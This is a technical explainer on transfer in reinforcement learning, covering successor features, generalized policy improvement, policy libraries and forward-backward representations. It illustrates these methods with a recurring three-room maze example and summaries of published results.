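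*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* observes that training φ and ψ separately doesn't guarantee that the features will be easy to predict far ahead, so errors can build up over the two stages. TD-JEPA instead trains φ and ψ together on a single Bellman-type error, again with slowly updated copies as targets. However, preventing collapse only ensures that features differ between states, and doesn't settle which differences they should record.

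### Features from past rewards or from varied behaviour

A limited set of features can express only some goals, so choosing features means guessing which goals will come up. The most direct guess is that future goals will resemble past ones. Barreto and colleagues tested this in a four-room environment with three kinds of objects, whose rewards were redrawn at random for each of 250 tasks. One agent was given features that could express every such reward exactly. Others spent the first 20 tasks learning a shared set of features that could be used to predict each task's reward. The agents with learned features reached good performance sooner, even though their features expressed the rewards only approximately. Barreto and colleagues suggest that this happened because the learned features were nonzero almost everywhere, which gave the agent something to learn from at each step, whereas the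 exact features were 0 until the agent touched an object.

This worked because every new task assigned new rewards to the same kinds of objects. If all past tasks in the three-room maze had given A and B equal rewards, a single feature for "A or B" would have fitted those tasks perfectly, but the agent could not have used it to represent a new task that rewarded A and B differently.

An agent can also learn features without any rewards, by trying to behave in varied ways. In methods such as VISR and APS, it receives a random instruction vector, follows the matching policy, and trains its features so that the instruction can be inferred from the states it visits. The features then record differences that the agent can bring about. This approach assumes that future goals will concern those differences, which seems sensible because there is little use in a goal that the agent can't influence.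 But the agent can bring about many differences, and the training criterion doesn't identify which ones will matter. Touati and colleagues report a dispute over whether such methods learn without rewards. Training used signals that an episode had ended, and in some common environments these are closely related to the task, for example because an episode ends when the robot falls over. Without the signals, results dropped sharply.

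### Laplacian eigenfunctions

A third approach derives features from the layout of the environment. *Laplacian eigenfunctions* are the patterns that change most slowly as an agent explores. A network learns them by making the features of successive states as similar as possible while keeping the features uncorrelated and equally large overall. Without the second condition, constant features would again be optimal. On a ring, the slowest patterns after the constant are the sine and cosine from the earlier example. In two rooms joined by a door, the slowest one is positive in one room and negative in the other.

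We can see why slow patterns are useful by looking at a fixed policy with transition matrix T. Suppose that one step of the dynamics multiplies a feature by a constant λ, so that Tφ = λφ. Such a feature is an eigenvector of T. After two steps the factor is λ², after three λ³, and the discounted sum is

ψ = (λ + γλ² + γ²λ³ + …)φ = λφ/(1 − γλ)

With γ = 0.9, a slow pattern with λ = 0.99 has a successor feature about 9 times as large as the feature itself. For a fast pattern with λ = 0.1, the factor is about 0.11, because its ups and downs soon average out. The slow part of a reward therefore affects long-run values about 80 times as much as a fast part of the same size. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) uses eigenvectors of the transition matrix as features, so the agent can calculate ψ by multiplication and only has to learn w.

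Choosing the slowest patterns as features assumes that future goals will vary smoothly over the environment, or that a smooth approximation will lead to the same decisions. If the agent could walk back and forth in the three-room maze, the slowest pattern would separate the left side from the right and give A and B the same value. With only this pattern and a constant, the agent would repeat the mistake it made with the "A or B" feature. It would need a faster pattern as well to tell the rooms apart. Even so, Laplacian eigenfunctions did best among the separately learned features in the benchmarks by Touati and colleagues.

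### Ollivier's optimal features

All these choices rest on plausible arguments about what makes a good feature. In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) instead asks which features would give an agent the most reward, on average, over goals unknown in advance. He finds that the same features are optimal for three families of random goals. In the first, every combination of state and action has its own random reward. In the second, the agent has to reach a single random target. In the third, rewards of random size and sign are scattered at random places.

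The best features are the reward functions that produce the largest advantages for their size. The *advantage* of an action is its value minus the average value of the actions that a reference policy would take in that state. For example, if going left is worth 9, going right is worth 5 and the policy picks each half the time, going left has an advantage of 2. A reward that is the same everywhere produces no advantage, since it gives no reason to prefer one action over another, so an agent with few features should not use one to represent it.

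In deterministic environments with γ close to 1, the optimal features have a more explicit form. Let P be the transition matrix between state–action pairs under the reference policy, and let Δ = I − γP. Its inverse, Δ⁻¹, is Dayan's version of the successor representation, which also counts the starting point. The optimal features are the leading eigenfunctions of Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)\*, where the star stands for the same process run backwards in time. Laplacian eigenfunctions come from Δ + Δ\*. The two sets agree if every move is as common as its reverse, but they differ in general. For example, a moving body can't reverse its speed in a single step. Ollivier thinks the similarity between the two sets may explain why Laplacian features work well. With γ near 0, the preference for slow patterns reverses, and fine detail matters most because the agent only has to compare the immediate rewards of its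 available actions.

Ollivier also shows that we can't tell which features are better by measuring how far the resulting values are from satisfying the Bellman equation for typical rewards. For random targets and for independent random rewards, the average squared error depends only on the number of independent features.

The theorem relies on the strong assumption that the agent incurs a large penalty for departing from the reference policy, and it holds up to an error that shrinks with the square of that penalty. Ollivier defends this assumption for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience, because they have reason to stay close to the recorded behaviour. But under a large penalty the agent barely changes its policy, and Ollivier shows that this amounts to one small step of improvement. The theorem therefore identifies the best features for starting to improve on old behaviour,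 which may not be the best for finding a distant optimum. As in the three-room maze, the first step can point the wrong way even when the agent can express the reward perfectly. The assumption of random rewards is also debatable, because they favour no goal in particular, while the goals people set usually have some structure. The theorem also does not provide a method for learning the features.

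### Keeping the immediate reward separate

*SUAF* (Tang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides a learning method and changes what the features have to represent. It splits an action's advantage into two parts. The immediate part is the reward for the action minus the average reward for the policy's actions in that state. The delayed part is everything the action changes later. If the agent knows the reward function, it can calculate the immediate part exactly, so it only needs features for the delayed part.

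Tang and colleagues prove that using features to represent the whole advantage wastes capacity, because immediate rewards can differ independently for every action in every state and no short list of features can summarize them all. With 100 states and four actions, any approximation with fewer than 300 features has a worst-case error above a fixed minimum. The delayed part of the advantage depends on the action only through the states it leads to, so 99 features are always enough to represent that part exactly. With fewer than 99, the features that Tang and colleagues derive have the smallest possible error for the delayed part, both on average over random rewards and in the worst case. In this sense, their method assumes less about future goals than any other discussed here, though its features still depend on one reference policy.

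In the three-room maze, an agent that knew the reward in each room could choose correctly between A and B at the junction, no matter how crude its features were. At the start, A and B are one step further away, so the agent would still need features that distinguish them.

Tang and colleagues tested their method in two grid environments and a simulated taxi task. They measured how much of the gap between the recorded behaviour and the best possible policy each method closed. On goals held out from training, their method closed 87%, 64% and 30% of the gap, compared with 47%, 39% and 9% for the best alternative in each case. On the other goals, their method led only in the taxi task. In the two grid environments it closed 77% and 51% of the gap, while TD-JEPA closed 99% and 90%.

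Splitting off the immediate part helps only when that part is not zero. It is zero if the reward depends solely on the agent's current state, because the reward is then the same for every action. When the immediate part is not zero, the agent has to know the reward for each action before choosing, and it may not know this if it is still discovering the new goal by trial and error.

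## Generalized policy improvement: choosing among old policies under a new goal

An agent with one stored policy can score it exactly under new rewards and still choose badly, because each score is for taking one action and then following the old policy. An agent that has solved several tasks can keep the successor features of every policy it has learned, and one of those policies may take the right actions later on, even if the agent learned it for a different goal. Barreto and colleagues turned this idea into a rule called *generalized policy improvement* (GPI) in the paper that named successor features.

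### Scoring every stored policy

Suppose the agent has a library of policies π₁, π₂, … with successor features ψ₁, ψ₂, …, and the goal changes to the weights w. The agent first scores every action under every policy:

Qᵢ(s,a) = ψᵢ(s,a)·w

This step is called *generalized policy evaluation*. The agent then takes the action with the highest score from any policy:

π(s) = the action a with the largest value of maxᵢ Qᵢ(s,a)

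Generalized policy improvement chooses among the old policies again in every state, so the agent isn't tied to any one of them. Each decision takes little computation. With 250 policies, four actions and four features, it takes 4,000 multiplications.

In the three-room maze, the agent already has a policy that goes left and then to A, which it learned when the rewards in A, B and C were 10, 0 and 5. Suppose it also trains on rewards of 0, 5 and 10 and learns a second policy, which goes right to C. While exploring, it learns that B is the better turn at the junction, so the second policy would turn to B if it got there. The second policy's counts after going left are therefore 0.9 for B and 0 for A.

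Now the rewards become 0, 10 and 5:

| Action | Score under the policy that ends in A | Score under the policy that ends in C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left at the start | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Right at the start | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| To A at the junction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To B at the junction | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The agent goes left, turns to B and earns 9, the highest possible reward in this maze. Following the better of the two stored policies to the end would earn only 4.5, and following the other would earn 0. Neither policy ever ends in B, but the agent gets there by going left, as one of them would, and then turning to B, as the other would.

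The policy that ends in A didn't affect this decision, since the other policy's scores are at least as high everywhere. It matters when the rewards return to 10, 0 and 5. Left then scores 0 under the policy that ends in C, because that policy would turn to the empty room B, but 9 under the policy that ends in A. An agent with both policies makes the best choice under either set of rewards, without needing to know in advance which policy will help.

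### Why the combined policy is never worse

Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy does at least as well as every policy in the library, from every state and after every action. The theorem extends Bellman's policy improvement theorem, which covers a single old policy.

The proof is short if the scores are exact. Let Qmax(s,a) be the highest score that any stored policy gives to action a in state s. Let B be the operation that takes a table of scores Q and replaces each entry with the expected next reward plus the discounted score of the action that the combined policy π takes next:

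(BQ)(s,a) = E[ R(s′) + γQ(s′,π(s′)) ]

We need two facts about B. It is monotone, meaning that raising entries of Q never lowers entries of BQ. And if we apply it repeatedly to any table, the result converges to the true values of π.

We start from Qmax. The combined policy always takes the action with the highest Qmax, so for every stored policy πᵢ

(BQmax)(s,a) = E[ R(s′) + γ max Qmax(s′,a′) ] ≥ E[ R(s′) + γQᵢ(s′,πᵢ(s′)) ] = Qᵢ(s,a)

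with the maximum taken over the next action a′. The inequality holds because the highest score in s′ is at least as high as the score πᵢ gives to its own action there. The last step is the Bellman equation for πᵢ. Since this holds for every stored policy, BQmax is at least as large as Qmax in every entry. By monotonicity, applying B again can't lower any entry, and neither can any later round. The tables converge to the values of π, so these values are at least as large as Qmax.

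If the scores can be wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε for γ = 0.9. Overestimates are the main danger because the agent takes the action with the highest score, so a single overestimate can determine its choice. Barreto and colleagues limit this effect by continuing to train whichever stored policy supplied the highest score.

Even with exact scores, the theorem guarantees only a minimum return. Suppose the agent had trained its second policy on rewards of 5, 0 and 10. That policy also ends in C, but at the junction it would turn to A. Both stored policies would then give Left a score of 0 under the new rewards, so the agent would go right and earn 4.5. This matches the better of the two old policies, as the theorem guarantees, but it is half of what the agent could have earned. GPI can find a good route only if, at each step, some stored policy would do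 well enough on the rest of the route to give the best action the highest score.

### Several agents at once

The proof also assumes that the stored predictions stay correct while the agent mixes its policies. This holds for one agent in a fixed environment but can fail in a team, where each agent is part of the others' environment.

Suppose two robots are carrying a table. One earns 10 if the table reaches the kitchen, and the other earns 10 if it reaches the hall. The library contains one joint policy in which both pull toward the kitchen and one in which both pull toward the hall, each worth 10 to the team. If each robot applies GPI to its own reward, one pulls toward the kitchen and the other toward the hall, because each robot's value estimates assume that the other will help. The table doesn't move, so the team earns 0.

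Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, prove that a team whose members apply GPI separately can do worse than every joint policy in its library. This can happen even when each agent's reward depends only on its own action, because the other agents' actions still affect the next state. Switching the whole team to one stored joint policy at a time always avoids this problem, but it can't serve goals that differ between agents. Zhao and Li therefore train a second layer that chooses a stored policy for each agent based on what the others have to do. In a simulation of a city's traffic signals with nearly 200 agents, this method performed as well as policies retrained from scratch for each goal.

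### How far from the best policy

A floor set by old policies does not tell us how much better the best policy for the new goal would be. Barreto and colleagues' second theorem bounds this gap. It assumes that each stored policy is optimal for its own weights wⱼ:

Q\*(s,a) − Q(s,a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ( φmax · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε )

Q\* is the value under the best policy for the new weights w, and Q is the value under the combined policy. φmax is the length of the longest feature vector, and ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the ordinary distance between the new weights and those of old task j. An agent should therefore do well on a new task if it has already solved one with similar weights.

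The formula comes from comparing two reward functions that differ by at most δ in every state. The value of any fixed policy then differs by at most δ/(1 − γ) between them, and so does the best possible value. A policy optimal for one therefore falls short of the best possible value under the other by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). Barreto and colleagues bound δ by φmax times the distance between the weights. By the first theorem, the combined policy does no worse than the old one.

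In the maze, we can use one feature for each room, so φmax is 1. The new weights, (0, 10, 5), are about 14.14 away from (10, 0, 5) and about 7.07 away from (0, 5, 10). With γ = 0.9 and exact scores, the bound on the loss is 20 × 7.07, or about 141. The best possible value from the start is 9, and the agent loses none of it.

The bound is loose partly because it allows for a difference in reward on every step forever, while a trip through the maze collects one reward. It also doesn't account for any gain from combining policies. The proof compares the best policy with the single nearest old one, so when the scores are exact, the same bound holds for an agent that follows that old policy without using GPI.

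In principle, a designer could use the bound to plan a library that covers every goal by spacing the training weights closely enough, but the number of policies soon becomes impractical. Suppose there are three features, each weight lies between −1 and 1, φmax is 1 and γ is 0.9. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, every possible goal must lie within 0.05 of a stored one, which takes more than 15,000 policies. Barreto and colleagues also suggest storing a new policy only if its weights are far enough from those already in the library.

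### Experiments with navigation and a robot arm

The first experiments showed that GPI can work much better than the bound suggests. In Barreto and colleagues' four-room environment, the agent had to reach a goal region while picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones. Each of the 250 tasks lasted 20,000 transitions. When the task changed, the agent received a signal, stored its current policy and began a new one.

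Barreto and colleagues compared an agent that used successor features with GPI to two other agents. One relearned its values for each task. The other used probabilistic policy reuse, an earlier method in which an agent picks an old policy at the start of an episode, favouring those that have earned more, and follows it part of the time. Policy reuse earned roughly twice the average reward of relearning, and successor features with GPI earned more than twice as much as policy reuse.

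Successor features alone could have produced this advantage, since they let an agent score its latest policy as soon as it knows the new rewards. To test this, Barreto and colleagues ran the agent without GPI. This version started ahead of policy reuse but ended at about the same level, while the agent with GPI stayed ahead of both throughout. Separating predictions from rewards therefore improved the agent's early performance, and choosing among old policies accounted for most of the lasting gain.

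In the other experiment, a simulated arm with two joints had to move its tip to one of twelve targets. The agent trained on four of them, for 200,000 transitions each. It soon reached near-optimal performance on each training target, and its performance on the other eight also improved, although it had no policies for them. However, its features were the distances to all twelve targets, so it had learned to predict how close its policies would bring the arm to the eight test targets without ever receiving a reward for approaching them.

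### Rewards outside the span

The first theorem holds for any reward function if the agent has the right scores, but successor features give exact scores only for rewards within the span of the features. The second theorem covers only those rewards, because it measures the distance between lists of weights. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) extends the second theorem to all other rewards. The agent acts on a reward function that its features can express, and the bound gains a term proportional to the largest difference between that function and the real one. The guarantee weakens gradually as the real reward moves away from the span, but it can become very weak. For example, if the agent has a single feature for "A or B" in the maze and expects 5 in each room when the true rewards are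 0 and 10, the new term adds 20 × 5 = 100 to the bound.

The same paper proposes a simple way to get features by using the rewards of the training tasks. Each successor feature is then an ordinary value, what one stored policy would earn on one training task. The agent can learn these values from the rewards it receives, rather than having to learn long-run predictions of features that are still changing, which had made training unstable in practice.

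Barreto and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional room with televisions, balls, hats and balloons, where the agent saw only a first-person image. It trained on a few tasks with no negative rewards and then faced new combinations, such as collecting one kind of object while avoiding another. It only had to fit new reward weights, so it performed well almost immediately. Agents that learned new values needed far more experience, although on some tasks they eventually matched or beat it. An agent that began with GPI and then trained a new policy for the task beat the others on almost all tasks.

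In another test, the training tasks always gave two kinds of objects the same reward, so the agent couldn't represent a difference between them. This hurt performance on some new tasks but usually had little effect. Conversely, the features can express a new goal when the policies are useless for it. Barreto and colleagues give the example of training only on tasks with negative rewards. The features span the same rewards as before, but the best policy in every training task is to stand still, so the agent has no useful behaviour to draw on when an object becomes valuable. They left open how to choose a set of policies that works well across many goals.

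### Training policies that collect one thing and avoid the rest

Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, propose a set of policies for environments in which the agent can collect each feature without touching the others. They train one policy per feature, giving that feature a positive weight and all the others negative weights, and call the result a *set of independent policies*. If moves are reliable, GPI over this set earns the largest possible total reward for any weights, so two policies are enough for two features even though there are infinitely many goals.

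The negative weights are essential. Alver and Precup used a grid of 100 squares with red and green items, which Barreto and others had introduced in 2020. The usual library has one policy trained to collect red items, with no reward or penalty for green ones, and another trained with the colours swapped. This library failed on goals that reward one colour and penalize the other. The red-collecting policy picks up any green items in its way, so its successor features predict green items whenever it heads for red ones. When green items carry a penalty, these predictions lower the estimated value of going for red, even if the agent could easily walk around the green items. The library of independent policies did well on all 17 test goals, and adding as many as three more policies made no difference.

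The theorem covers undiscounted total reward, which is the same whether a policy collects everything quickly or takes much longer. It also doesn't apply when moves have random outcomes, because the agent may accidentally run into an item it is trying to avoid.

### Optimistic linear support

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, drop these restrictions. They point out that learning policies for many reward weights is the same problem as balancing several objectives, such as speed and energy use, and researchers already had algorithms for that. They adapt one that repeatedly finds the weights where the current library of policies might fall furthest short, then trains a new policy for those weights.

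The method works because a policy's expected total reward from the start is ψ·w. Plotted against the weights, this is a straight line when there are two features and a flat surface when there are more. The value of the best stored policy follows whichever line is highest, so it bends at *corner weights*, where two policies tie for best. An existing theorem shows that the gap between the best stored policy and the best possible one is always largest at a corner (counting the extreme weights, where one feature has all the weight), so the algorithm only needs to check corners.

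Suppose a delivery robot has one feature for parcels delivered and another for energy saved, with weights w and 1 − w. Training on each feature alone produces one policy with totals of 10 for parcels and 0 for energy, and another with totals of 0 and 10. The two policies tie at w = 0.5, where each is worth 5. Training with these weights produces a third policy with totals of 7 and 7, which is worth 7.

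The new corners are at w = 0.3 and w = 0.7, where the best stored policies are again worth 7. Before training there, the algorithm calculates how much it could gain. No policy can deliver more than 10 parcels, because the robot already has the best policy for parcels alone. No policy can have totals that add up to more than 14, because the best policy at equal weights is worth 7. At w = 0.7, the best totals these limits allow are 10 and 4, which are worth 8.2, so training can gain at most 1.2. The algorithm is called "optimistic" because it uses these upper limits to decide which corner to try first. If training at both corners finds nothing worth more than 7, the three policies are enough for every w.

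A *convex coverage set* is a library that contains an optimal policy for every choice of weights. Alegre and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds one in a finite number of rounds, and that GPI over this library is optimal for every goal the weights can express. In the three-room maze, one policy for each room is enough. This guarantee is much stronger than the distance-based bound, which would require thousands of policies.

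The proof assumes that each round of training finds the best policy for its weights, and that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Requiring them to add up to 1 isn't restrictive, because rescaling a goal doesn't change its best policy. But non-negative weights can't penalize a feature, so a designer who wants the agent to be able to avoid one has to add a copy of that feature with the opposite sign.

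GPI can make a partial library of policies almost as good as a complete one. In a standard test, a submarine chooses between nearby treasures and more valuable ones further away. After training three policies, the agent could combine them to produce every policy in the full coverage set. With a simulated arm and four targets, the algorithm solved the test tasks after training five policies, while other methods of choosing training tasks had not matched it after fifteen. Alegre and colleagues also tested the set of independent policies in a four-room environment. It performed poorly there, probably because they discounted rewards.

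The weakness of coverage sets is that their size often grows exponentially with the number of features. *Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) avoids listing policies by computing all the successor features that any policy could achieve. An agent can then read off the best policy for any weights. But the algorithm needs an accurate model of the environment and works only in small environments.

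### Changing the weights along the way

GPI uses the same weights throughout a task, which rules out some simple goals. A robot that has to collect all red parcels before touching a green one should avoid green parcels at first and seek them later, so no single weight for green parcels is right the whole time. Murphy describes a remedy called the *option keyboard*, in which a higher-level policy picks a set of weights based on the current state, and GPI uses them to choose the next action. *The Option Keyboard (2021)* compares the stored policies to keys and their combinations to chords.

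The agent has to learn the higher-level policy, but this is often easier than learning to act from scratch, because it can keep the same weights for many steps. Alver and Precup gave an agent the task of collecting all items of one colour before any of the other. With a library of independent policies, it learned faster and ended up with more reward than with the usual library.

The option keyboard still needs a suitable set of policies to combine. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) derives them from the agent's successor representation, so a designer doesn't have to supply them. In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) look for a small library of policies that is enough for every goal. Their algorithm trains the higher-level policy on corner weights, then checks whether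 the agent could do better in any state by taking a different action for one step. If it could, no combination of the stored policies produces that action, so the algorithm trains a new policy for those weights and adds it to the library.

Alegre and colleagues prove that the finished library is never larger than a coverage set, and that the keyboard can use it to act optimally for any non-negative weights. The keyboard can also act optimally for a reward outside the span if, in every state, the best action is also the best one for some choice of weights, as with the red and green parcels.

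In a simulated mining task with three features, the method came close to optimal performance with two or three stored policies. On a robot arm that moves blocks, the method's lead over optimistic linear support grew as the number of features rose from two to eight. These comparisons put the method at a slight disadvantage, because it had to use half of its training budget on the higher-level policy.

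The smaller library requires more learning elsewhere. For goals within the span, the agent can train the higher-level policy in advance with the weights as an input, and then act on new weights immediately. For a goal such as collecting red items before green ones, it has to train a higher-level policy after it learns the goal. It can reuse what it knows about where its old policies lead, but it has to learn by trial and error when to use them.

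## Training one agent in advance for many rewards

An agent with a library of policies has to train each one separately, and choosing among them takes longer as the library grows. Another approach is to train a single network that takes the goal as an input. If the network generalizes well between goals, the agent can pursue a goal it never trained on, without further training or planning. Researchers call this *zero-shot* reinforcement learning.

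Touati and colleagues point out that an agent with unlimited computation could list every possible reward up to some precision and learn the best policy for each. A practical method has to use what the policies have in common. For example, an agent that can get from place A to place B and from B to C already knows a way from A to C.

### Universal successor features

A network for *universal successor features* takes a state, an action and a *task vector* z, which contains one reward weight for each feature. It outputs ψ(s,a,z), the successor features of a policy π_z that suits those weights:

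π_z(s) = the action a with the largest value of ψ(s,a,z)·z

The network takes the task vector as an input that specifies which policy's future to predict. The same vector also supplies the weights used to score that future.

Suppose such a network has learned the three-room maze perfectly, with one feature for each room. For z = (10, 0, 5), π_z goes left and then to A, so the prediction for going left is (0.9, 0, 0) and the score is 9. For z = (0, 10, 5), π_z goes left and then to B, so the prediction for going left changes to (0, 0.9, 0) and the score is again 9. The agent with a single table of counts failed in this second case because its count of visits to B stayed at 0.

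To train the network, we draw a recorded transition and a random z, then apply the usual Bellman update for the successor features of π_z. Touati and colleagues got better results by training only the product ψ(s,a,z)·z, which is all the agent needs to choose actions. But training only the product doesn't ensure that ψ gives correct values for π_z under other sets of weights, which generalized policy improvement requires.

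For a new reward, the agent finds z by regressing the reward on the features, then follows π_z. If the network's predictions are exact for every z, the resulting policy is optimal for any reward in the span of the features. This guarantee is stronger than that of generalized policy improvement, but it assumes that training has in effect solved every goal in advance. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* adds that the time to select a policy this way doesn't depend on how many policies the network represents.

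### The forward-backward representation

Universal successor features still need someone, or a separate stage of training, to supply the features. Touati and Ollivier removed this requirement in 2021 with the *forward-backward representation* (FB), which learns features and predictions together. It starts from the successor measure, which counts visits to regions instead of single states. For any region X,

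M(s,a,X) = Pr(s₁ in X) + γPr(s₂ in X) + γ²Pr(s₃ in X) + …

where the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. For a robot, X could be one square metre of floor. We can get a value by dividing the space into small regions, multiplying the expected visits to each by the reward there, and adding up the results.

FB approximates the successor measure with two networks that each output a list of d numbers:

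M(s,a,s̃) ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(s̃) ρ(s̃)

The forward network F takes the agent's current state, its action and the task vector. The backward network B takes a state s̃ that the agent might visit later. ρ(s̃) is how common s̃ is in the training data, and the product F·B estimates how often the agent will visit s̃ relative to ρ(s̃).

Putting this approximation into the formula for values gives

Q(s,a) = Σ M(s,a,s̃)r(s̃) ≈ F(s,a,z)· Σ ρ(s̃)B(s̃)r(s̃) = F(s,a,z)·E[B(s̃)r(s̃)]

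The expectation on the right no longer depends on the agent's state or action. At test time, the agent takes a sample of recorded states, multiplies the output of B for each by the reward there, and averages the results. It uses this average as its task vector, z = E[B r], and takes the action that maximizes F(s,a,z)·z. If the goal is to reach a particular state g, z is B(g).

We can check this in the three-room maze. Suppose the junction, the corridor and the three rooms are equally common in the data, so ρ is 0.2 for each. Suppose also that the backward network gives each state its own marker, as in a table. With rewards of 10 in room A and 5 in room C, z is 2 for room A and 1 for room C. After going left, the expected number of visits to room A is 0.9, so F's entry for room A is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and the score for going left is 4.5 × 2 = 9. If rooms A and B swap rewards, the 2 in z moves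 to room B. F then predicts the visits of a policy that turns to room B, and the score for going left is still 9.

If the approximation is exact, π_z is optimal for the reward that produced z. F(s,a,z)·z is then the true value of each action under π_z, and π_z always takes the action with the highest value, so no change of action in any state could improve it.

FB is closely related to universal successor features. Touati and colleagues show that F contains the successor features of a rescaled version of B. Constant features can satisfy the Bellman equation for successor features, but the condition on F and B is stricter. If F and B were 0 everywhere, they would wrongly predict that the agent never visits any state. FB therefore doesn't need a reconstruction error to stop its features from collapsing.

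### The training loss and its circular dependency

F and B learn from the Bellman equation for visits, in which arriving in a state counts as a reward of 1. To train them, we draw a recorded transition from s to s′, an unrelated recorded state s̃ and a task vector z, and reduce

( F(s,a,z)·B(s̃) − γF̄(s′,a′,z)·B̄(s̃) )² − 2F(s,a,z)·B(s′), where a′ is the action of π_z in s′

on average over many draws. F̄ and B̄ are slowly updated copies of the networks, which provide a stable target. The first term makes the prediction for the unrelated state equal to γ times the prediction from one step later. The second term raises the prediction for the state in which the agent actually arrived. Apart from a constant, the two terms together are the squared error in the Bellman equation, and we can calculate them without knowing ρ. A further penalty keeps the outputs of B uncorrelated and equally large,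 because otherwise the networks could double B and halve F without changing the product.

The target contains the action a′, which creates a circular dependency. F has to predict the visits of π_z, the policy that maximizes F·z. An update that improves F can change the policy, which makes the old predictions wrong for the new policy.

With a fixed policy, each round of Bellman updates shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ, which guarantees convergence. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that FB's update lacks this property. The usual proof fails for FB, and whether training still converges is an open problem.

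Zheng and colleagues also trained FB on a problem with three states and three actions, small enough to solve exactly. After 100,000 training steps, the error in the predicted visit ratios had levelled off at about 0.04, and the policies still differed slightly from the best ones. The predicted values also didn't change exactly as they should when the reward was rescaled or shifted by a constant. The errors are small, but a method that converges should be able to solve a problem of this size exactly.

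### Which goals the agent practises

Every z drawn while training FB stands for a reward function, and π_z learns to maximize that reward. The recorded data contain no rewards, and papers often describe the training as reward-free. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* instead classifies methods that train on made-up rewards as "pseudo reward-free". The designer's choice of how to draw z determines which goals the agent practises.

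The usual choice is to draw z uniformly from all directions. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) shows that this makes training inefficient when there are many features. The laws of physics limit what a body can do, so its possible behaviours differ along relatively few directions in the space of features. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to all of them. Under the corresponding reward, every policy earns nearly the same amount, so the agent gets little information about which behaviour is better.

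Bendib and colleagues prove that the variance in reward between policies, averaged over uniformly drawn task vectors, equals the total variance of the behaviours divided by the number of features. If behaviours vary along five directions, with a variance of 1 along each, the average variance in reward is 5/50 = 0.1 with 50 features. With 1,000 features it is 0.005, and noise in training can easily hide such small differences.

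Bendib and colleagues address this by drawing task vectors from recorded behaviour. They take random stretches of the recordings, add up the discounted features along each one, and scale the sum to length 1. The result is the task vector of that length that rewards the stretch most. They then fit a probability distribution to these vectors and draw z from it during training, leaving the rest of each algorithm unchanged.

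They tested this on a simulated cheetah, walker and quadruped, with tasks such as running, jumping and flipping over. The new sampling improved performance by 20% on average across several ways of learning features, including FB. With uniform sampling, scores often fell rapidly above 100 features, and the cheetah and walker came close to failing completely at 750 and 1,000 features. Scores stayed fairly stable with the new sampling. Mixing in some uniformly drawn tasks usually made performance worse.

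These gains come from practising a narrower range of goals. The test tasks are ordinary ways of moving, which the recordings probably contain in some form, so narrowing the range does little harm here. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour that is possible but rare in the recordings may be underrepresented. An agent that learns without seeing any real reward can therefore still be much better prepared for some goals than for others.

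### How many dimensions "all rewards" would need

In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021), Touati and Ollivier prove that a single representation can be used to optimize any reward, provided that F and B exactly reproduce the visits of every π_z. Zheng and colleagues show what this condition requires.

In a finite environment, one policy's discounted visits form a square table with a row and a column for each state–action pair. If the table counts the starting point, its rows are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. But a table whose entries are dot products of lists of d numbers has at most d independent rows. An exact F and B therefore need at least as many dimensions as there are state–action pairs, so an environment with 10,000 states and four actions requires at least 40,000. With continuous states, they need infinitely many. In practice,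 Bendib and colleagues used 50 dimensions by default, and Jajoo and colleagues used 512 in their main comparison.

With fewer dimensions, different rewards can produce the same task vector. Suppose the backward network gives the same output for rooms A and B in the maze, and the data contain both equally often. A reward of 10 in one room and −10 in the other then averages out to z = 0, the same as no reward, so z gives the agent no basis for choosing which way to turn at the junction. If we multiply both rewards by 1,000, z is still 0, but the error in the agent's values is 1,000 times as large. Zheng and colleagues prove that for any F and B with too few dimensions, the error in the predicted optimal values is arbitrarily large for some rewards.

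This theorem rules out accurate values for every reward, but an agent with wrong values can still choose the right actions. On the ring of positions from the section on successor features, two features were enough for an agent to reach any position by the shortest route, although they couldn't express the reward exactly. We therefore can't tell from the theorem how much reward an agent will lose on the goals people actually set.

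Touati and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that, with finitely many dimensions, FB guarantees optimal behaviour only for rewards in the span of B. Successor features have the same limitation. FB has the advantage of determining the span by training it to find the features that best summarize the visits of many policies, and a designer can enlarge the span just by increasing d.

### One-step FB

Zheng and colleagues propose a simpler method, *one-step FB*, that removes the circular dependency. It predicts only which states the policy that produced the recordings will visit. F no longer takes z as an input, and the next action in the training loss comes from the recordings instead of from π_z. Because the target policy is fixed, training has a well-defined solution. On the three-state problem, all the errors fell below one ten-millionth within 40,000 steps. This result isn't directly comparable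 with FB's, because one-step FB predicts visits for a single policy, whereas FB has to predict them for the best policy for every goal.

A second network then learns to choose the action with the largest score F(s,a)·z for randomly drawn task vectors z. At test time, the agent again computes z = E[B r] and acts immediately. But each score is computed as if the agent will go back to behaving as in the recordings after the next action, so the agent makes only one step of policy improvement.

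One-step FB therefore has the same weakness as a single table of counts, one that universal successor features and FB were designed to avoid. In the three-room maze, if the recordings came from an agent that always turned to A, one-step FB would miss the best route after the rewards at A and B were swapped. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that its policies may be suboptimal when a goal requires several steps of policy improvement.

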